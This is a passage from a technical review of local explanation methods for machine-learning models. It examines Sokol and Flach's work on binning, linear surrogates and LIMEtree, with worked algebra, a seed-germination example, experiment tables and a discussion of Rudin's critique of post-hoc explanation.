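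The local results are also less local than the 30% limit suggests. Every occupied region contains at least one row, so the largest housing neighbourhood must include at least 337 of the 506 rows (67%), and the largest diabetes neighbourhood at least 245 of 442 (55%).

The design favours trees in two further ways. Standard trees choose their splits to reduce Gini impurity or squared error, the same measures Sokol and Flach use to score them. Sokol and Flach acknowledge this and say the similarity led them to trees. They also scored the trees on the rows used to fit them. A tree with enough leaves would reach an impurity of 0 even with shuffled labels, as long as no two identical rows had different labels. Quartile bins are computed without the labels, so they cannot overfit them in this way.

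A better test would score both methods on new rows. That would be easy with a real black box, because the explainer can generate any number of rows and get predictions for them. Sokol and Flach had no black box in this experiment, so they used the true labels from the data sets. They argue that this does not affect the validity of the results, since a tree should capture whatever process produced the labels. But true labels contain noise. Two patients with nearly identical measurements may have different outcomes, whereas many models would give them similar predictions. Some of the trees' advantage may come from fitting differences that a black box would not reproduce, and the experiment cannot show how much.

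The comparison between trees and quartile bins also changes two things at once, the same fault Sokol and colleagues had found in Laugel's comparison with LIME. The trees use the labels and can divide each part of the data space differently, whereas quartile bins ignore the labels and make every cut across the whole table. A grid of class-aware bins, with each column's cuts chosen from the predictions, would have shown which difference mattered more.

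The case for class-aware binning rests on the example with eight values as well as this experiment. The example shows that quartile cuts can miss the point where the predictions change, and that a better cut can fix this. It remains uncertain from the experiment how large the benefit is for real models and new data.

### Earlier class-aware binning

In both versions of their paper, Sokol and Flach write that, to the best of their knowledge, class-aware discretisation was absent from the explainability literature. But at least one working tool already used it. *localModel* (Biecek and Staniak, 2021), a variant of LIME for the programming language R, divides each column into parts based on the column's local behaviour. The 2021 version predates the 2024 paper, and the index page *Package: localModel 0.5* dates the description of the method to December 2018, before the preprint.

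ModelOriented's *Methodology behind localModel package* describes the steps. For a numerical column, the package varies the explained row's value while holding its other values fixed, and records how the black box's prediction changes. It then fits a decision tree, at most two levels deep, to that curve. The range that contains the explained value becomes the part, and all other values become a single "baseline". In the example with values 1 to 8, a tree fitted to the curve would cut at 3.5, which is the class-aware solution.

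This makes localModel's binning both class-aware and local, as Sokol and Flach recommend. Garreau and von Luxburg also note that it chooses its bins separately for each explained row. But the other problems remain. The baseline can still combine low and high values that have different predictions, and the package maps codes back to rows by picking random values from the original data. Because localModel varies one column at a time, it can also miss a threshold that appears only when another column changes.

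LIME is a partial counterexample, since its documentation lists "entropy" as an alternative to quartile bins and notes that a discretiser may use the training labels. Entropy is another common measure of how mixed a set of labels is. This option is supervised, but it is global and uses the training labels unless the user supplies the black box's predictions instead. In their review of earlier work, Sokol and Flach also describe RuleFit, a 2008 method by Friedman and Popescu that extracts rules from a random forest and uses them as on/off features. A random forest learns its splits from labels, so these features are also class-aware.

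A narrow reading of "literature" might exclude software documentation, but it would still include RuleFit, so the claim that alternatives were absent is too strong. The criticism of common practice still holds because quartile bins were LIME's default.

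## Linear surrogates on tables, and decision trees as the alternative

On/off coding discards much of the information in the bins. Sokol and Flach argue that fitting a linear model to the codes adds another problem, because the weights depend on how many sampled rows fall in each region as well as on the black box. They support this with algebra for ordinary least squares, which they treat as a simplified version of LIME.

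### Deriving the weights

In a table with two columns, each row has a code $(x_1, x_2)$. Let $w_{11}$ be the number of sampled rows with the code (1,1), meaning that both values fall in the same bins as the explained row's values, and define $w_{10}$, $w_{01}$ and $w_{00}$ in the same way. Let $\bar y_1$ be the black box's average prediction over all rows with $x_1 = 1$, and $\bar y_2$ its average prediction over all rows with $x_2 = 1$.

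Without an intercept, the surrogate is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. Setting the derivative of the squared error for each weight to zero gives two equations:

$$(w_{11}+w_{10})\,\theta_1 + w_{11}\,\theta_2 = (w_{11}+w_{10})\,\bar y_1$$

$$w_{11}\,\theta_1 + (w_{11}+w_{01})\,\theta_2 = (w_{11}+w_{01})\,\bar y_2$$

Now let $r_1 = w_{11}/(w_{11}+w_{10})$ and $r_2 = w_{11}/(w_{11}+w_{01})$. These are the shares of rows with one part present that also have the other. The solution is

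$$\theta_1 = \frac{\bar y_1 - r_1\bar y_2}{1 - r_1 r_2}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{\bar y_2 - r_2\bar y_1}{1 - r_1 r_2}.$$

Two averages and two shares therefore determine the whole explanation. With an intercept $\theta_0$, the total number of rows $N$ and the overall average prediction $\bar y$ matter too:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \frac{w_{11}+w_{10}}{N} & \frac{w_{11}+w_{01}}{N} \\ 1 & 1 & r_1 \\ 1 & r_2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta_0 \\ \theta_1 \\ \theta_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \bar y \\ \bar y_1 \\ \bar y_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

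Sokol and Flach derive the same equation and note that it extends to any number of columns.

### Changing the explanation without changing the model

Sokol and Flach do not calculate numerical weights, but their toy grid of nine points is small enough to calculate them by hand. The predictions and sums below are a new calculation on that grid. Suppose a model predicts whether a seed will germinate (1) or not (0) from two columns, temperature and soil moisture. Each column has three bins, each cell of the grid contains one row, and the explained seed is warm with medium moisture.

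| | Dry | Medium moisture | Wet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm | 0 | 1 (explained) | 1 |
| Hot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here $x_1$ is 1 for warm seeds and $x_2$ is 1 for medium moisture, so the counts $w_{11}$, $w_{10}$, $w_{01}$ and $w_{00}$ are 1, 2, 2 and 4. The average prediction is 2/3 for warm seeds and 1/3 for medium moisture, and both shares are 1/3. Without an intercept, temperature gets a weight of 0.625 and moisture 0.125.

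Adding six more warm, dry seeds, for which the model still predicts 0, raises $w_{10}$ from 2 to 8 and lowers the average for warm seeds to 2/9. The table shows this effect and a variation on the model, which is discussed below.

| Case | Temperature, no intercept | Moisture, no intercept | Temperature, with intercept | Moisture, with intercept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original nine rows | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
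| Six more warm, dry rows | 0.192 | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.350 |
| Original rows, model predicts 1 in the four corners | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.5 |

The extra rows make moisture look more important than temperature, although the model and the bins are the same. Someone could deliberately play down temperature's role just by choosing which rows to send to the black box. Every row would be a valid input with a real prediction, so checking them one by one would reveal nothing wrong. A careless sampler could produce the same reversal by accident.

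Sokol and Flach compare bins that ignore the black box's predictions with class-aware bins, adding six rows to the class-aware example so that the two shares are 1/2 and 1/3 in both. If the average predictions also match, linear surrogates fitted without an intercept give identical explanations, even though the class-aware bins follow the black box much more closely. They add that this manipulation is easier when the black box returns only labels, because each added row then only has to fall on the right side of the decision boundary.

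The same algebra explains their claim that cutting a column into more than three bins is not necessarily beneficial. Only the two boundaries around the explained value matter. If that value is 70 and its bin runs from 40 to 80, extra cuts at 20 and 90 leave every row's code unchanged, so with the same sample the weights can't change either. Sokol and Flach attribute this to on/off coding, and expect finer bins to help if one part of the representation can combine several ranges.

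### Rows outside both bins

Sokol and Flach state that rows with the code (0,0) affect only the intercept and cannot contribute to the other weights, because both codes are zero and the surrogate's output for such a row is the intercept alone. They are right about the output, but the conclusion does not follow. Least squares chooses the intercept and the weights together, so a row that changes the intercept can also change the other weights.

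The last line of the table shows this. If the model also predicts 1 in the four corner cells, the weights fitted without an intercept stay the same, but those fitted with an intercept change to 0 and −0.5. In this balanced grid, each weight fitted with an intercept is the average prediction when the part is present minus the average when it is absent. The average for warm seeds is still 2/3, but the average for the other six has risen from 0 to 2/3, so the difference disappears. Sokol and Flach's equation is right, since its overall average $\bar y$ includes the corner rows, but they interpret it incorrectly. This error matters in practice because LIME fits an intercept.

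### From plain least squares to LIME

Plain least squares omits LIME's closeness weights and its regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, with 5,000 samples, the penalty has virtually no effect at LIME's default setting of 1, and that the coefficients begin to shrink noticeably only at a setting of around 1,000.

Weighting rows by closeness doesn't prevent the reversal either. With LIME's default bandwidth for two columns, a row gets a weight of about 0.72 if one value is outside the explained bin and 0.51 if both are. Fitting the seed example with these weights and an intercept gives coefficients of 0.71 for temperature and 0.21 for moisture on the original rows, and 0.37 and 0.44 after the six rows are added.

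LIME's sampling offers more protection because it gives every bin in a column the same chance. Two columns with quartile bins therefore produce the four codes in the ratio 1:3:3:9 on average. Adding warm, dry seeds to the training data could shift the bin boundaries, but it would not overload one cell in this way. The protection disappears if the explainer samples complete rows instead, as Sokol and Flach recommend for more stable explanations. Their advice to aim the replacement sampler at a well-defined region therefore matters for security as well as accuracy.

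Garreau and von Luxburg studied the same weights with probability theory. Their first analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), assumed a linear black box, normally distributed samples and closeness measured between the actual rows. They proved that columns the black box ignores then get a weight near zero, and that each column's LIME weight is proportional to the black box's slope for that column. But the constant of proportionality differs between columns. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, the weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, and reducing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 removed the second column from the explanation.

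Sokol and Flach object that this work presupposes a linear black box. The objection does not apply to Garreau and von Luxburg's later analysis, which covers any bounded model. It still assumes numerical columns, no regularisation, a large sample and an explained row within the range of the bins. When the bandwidth is large and each column has $p$ bins, the weight of column $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{same bin in column } j] - \mathbb{E}[f]\Bigr).$$

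With $p = 3$, this formula reproduces the weights of 0.667 and 0.167 in the seed example and 0 and −0.5 in the corner case. The overall average $\mathbb{E}[f]$ again includes rows outside every explained bin.

Garreau and von Luxburg's results also qualify the claim about three bins. For a linear model, LIME's weight for a column is the model's coefficient multiplied by a difference: the average value in the bin containing the explained value, minus the mean of the other bins' averages. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the explained value is 1. With five bins, the explained value's bin is centred on 0 and the others on −8, −4, 4 and 8, so the difference is zero and the column gets no weight, however much the model relies on it. With four bins, the difference is 3.33. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this effect over 100 runs with ten columns. The number of bins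 can therefore matter a great deal when changing it moves the boundaries around the explained value.

Sokol and Flach found that, for nonlinear models, a weight can change sign as the bandwidth changes. They also warn that LIME produces misleading artefacts when the black box is made of trees.

### Letting a tree choose the regions

Sokol and Flach recommend replacing the linear surrogate with a decision tree. A tree can learn from a table's original columns, so it chooses the bins and models the predictions in one step. It does not need to turn codes back into rows, and it can represent interactions, where the effect of one column depends on another.

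In the seed example, two cuts on temperature isolate the warm seeds, and one cut on moisture separates the dry ones. The tree has four leaves and reproduces all nine predictions. The six extra rows would not change its predictions, because they land in a leaf where every prediction is already 0. Because standard training picks one cut at a time, the extra rows could still change the order of the cuts and therefore any importance scores derived from the tree.

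The benefit depends on using the original columns. Warm, dry seeds and warm, wet seeds have the same on/off code, so a tree fitted to those codes would predict 0.5 for both.

However, a decision tree's cuts are all parallel to an axis. If a lender's model approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt, the boundary is diagonal, and a tree can only approximate it with a staircase of small cuts. A tree that follows such a boundary closely may be too large to read.

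### LIMEtree

Sokol and Flach developed the idea in *LIMEtree*, whose journal version appeared in 2025. LIME fits a separate linear model for each class, so its explanations for "golden retriever" and "Labrador retriever" may rely on different patches and be hard to reconcile. LIMEtree fits one regression tree to several classes, and each leaf holds an estimated probability for every class. The algorithm adds splits until the error falls below a limit the user sets.

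Their example is a photograph of a dog with a ball, cut into eight patches. The black box gives "tennis ball" 99.28%, "golden retriever" 0.67% and "Labrador retriever" 0.04%. A reader can use the tree to answer questions that combine classes. Hiding the ball changes the prediction to "golden retriever", at 97%. If the ball must stay visible, the smallest change that produces "golden retriever" is to hide three other patches, which raises that class's probability to 54%.

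Sokol and Flach prove two guarantees of full fidelity, meaning exact agreement with the black box. Both hold only if the black box always gives the same answer to the same input and the mapping between codes and data is deterministic.

The weaker guarantee covers explanations taken from the tree's structure, such as counterfactuals. For each leaf, the explainer finds the variation with the fewest parts removed and replaces the leaf's estimate with the black box's prediction for that variation. With three parts, for example, a leaf for "parts 1 and 3 absent" covers the codes (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). The corrected value is exact for (0,1,0) but may be wrong for (0,0,0).

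The stronger guarantee covers every possible variation, but the tree needs a leaf for each one. Eight patches require 256 leaves. At that size the tree is a lookup table of the black box's outputs, so it matches them perfectly by construction. It is still useful for finding counterfactuals, because a program can search all the leaves and show the reader only the shortest counterfactual.

Sokol and Flach tested LIMEtree against LIME on three image collections and two tables. The figures below are the average errors for the top three classes. The corrected trees had 75% of the maximum depth for images and 100% for tables.

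| Data and black box | LIME | Tree at 66% of maximum depth | Corrected tree | Complete tree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, RepVGG | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Wine, logistic regression | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.580 | 0.008 |
| Forest cover, neural network | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.351 | 0.007 |

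The ordinary trees were much more accurate than LIME on all five. Sokol and Flach describe this as better fidelity at two thirds of the complexity, but they measure a tree's complexity by its depth. With 12 patches, a tree at two thirds of its maximum depth has eight levels and up to 256 leaves, while LIME's linear model has 12 weights and an intercept. Much of the gain may come from the tree's greater capacity.

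On tables, the correction made the trees far worse than LIME. One code stands for many different rows, so a single row's prediction is a poor substitute for the leaf's average. These experiments also used quartile bins and on/off codes, so they do not test the tree that learns its own regions from the original columns. The main evidence for that version is still the 2024 paper's comparison of bins, which favoured trees in several ways.

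### Testing the parts and the readers

Sokol and Flach also ran a pilot study with eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning. Each saw a picture with three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, explained by six LIME charts and by one tree covering the same six classes. They answered questions such as how the cat's presence affects the model's confidence that the picture shows a dog. Participants answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree, yet all rated LIME easy or very easy to use and the tree difficult or very difficult.

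Sokol and Flach infer that people misread LIME's charts and were overconfident. They cite two user studies by Sokol with Small, Xuan and colleagues. The later one (2025) is about people reading more into an intelligible explanation than it specifies. The inference fits the pilot result, but eight people are too few to establish it. The difficulty ratings are also a problem for the proposed remedy. Sokol and Flach reply that software could extract short answers from the tree, but they did not test that version with participants.

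Trees can mislead readers as well. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, review earlier findings that people take the column at the top of a tree to be the most important one. They propose validating each component of an explainer separately, then in combination, and finally as a complete system with its intended users, much as programmers test individual functions before the whole application. An algorithm's output would need a technical check for correctness, while its presentation would need a study with people. Without that separation, evaluators could miss an error in an explanation because its chart is clear, or dismiss a correct explanation because its chart is confusing.

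The seed example supports the middle stage of this scheme. A test of the bins alone would give the same result before and after the six additions, because the bins did not change. The reversal appears only when the bins, the sample and the linear model are combined.

Sokol and Vogt also suggest that a new algorithm for counterfactual explanations would need only technical tests, because researchers have already studied such explanations thoroughly with people. This is hard to reconcile with their own warning that user study results often fail to carry over to new settings. They base their proposed scheme on a literature review and do not test it in the paper.

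### Whether to explain black boxes at all

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes used for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead, because a post-hoc explanation may not reflect what the black box does. If a short decision tree predicts loan defaults as well as a neural network does, a lender could use the tree and read its reasoning directly.

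Sokol and Flach reply briefly that better representations can answer some of this criticism by making explanations more faithful. In *LIMEtree*, they go further and present full fidelity as an answer to one of the main objections to such explanations.

The reply is partly convincing for images and text. A complete tree gives the black box's exact response to every combination of the chosen parts, and an organisation can apply it to a system already in use. But matching the black box on those inputs does not show how it reaches its answers. Two networks could respond identically to all 256 versions of one photograph and differently to another photograph.

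The reply is weaker for tables, where full fidelity is not guaranteed and interpretable models are often a realistic option. A small surrogate tree could replace the black box if it were accurate across the whole table, but not if it were accurate only near a single row. Local explanations are therefore still useful when the black box is clearly more accurate overall or when the person seeking the explanation cannot replace it. People can misread a tree even when it is the model itself, so Rudin's alternative also needs testing with readers.
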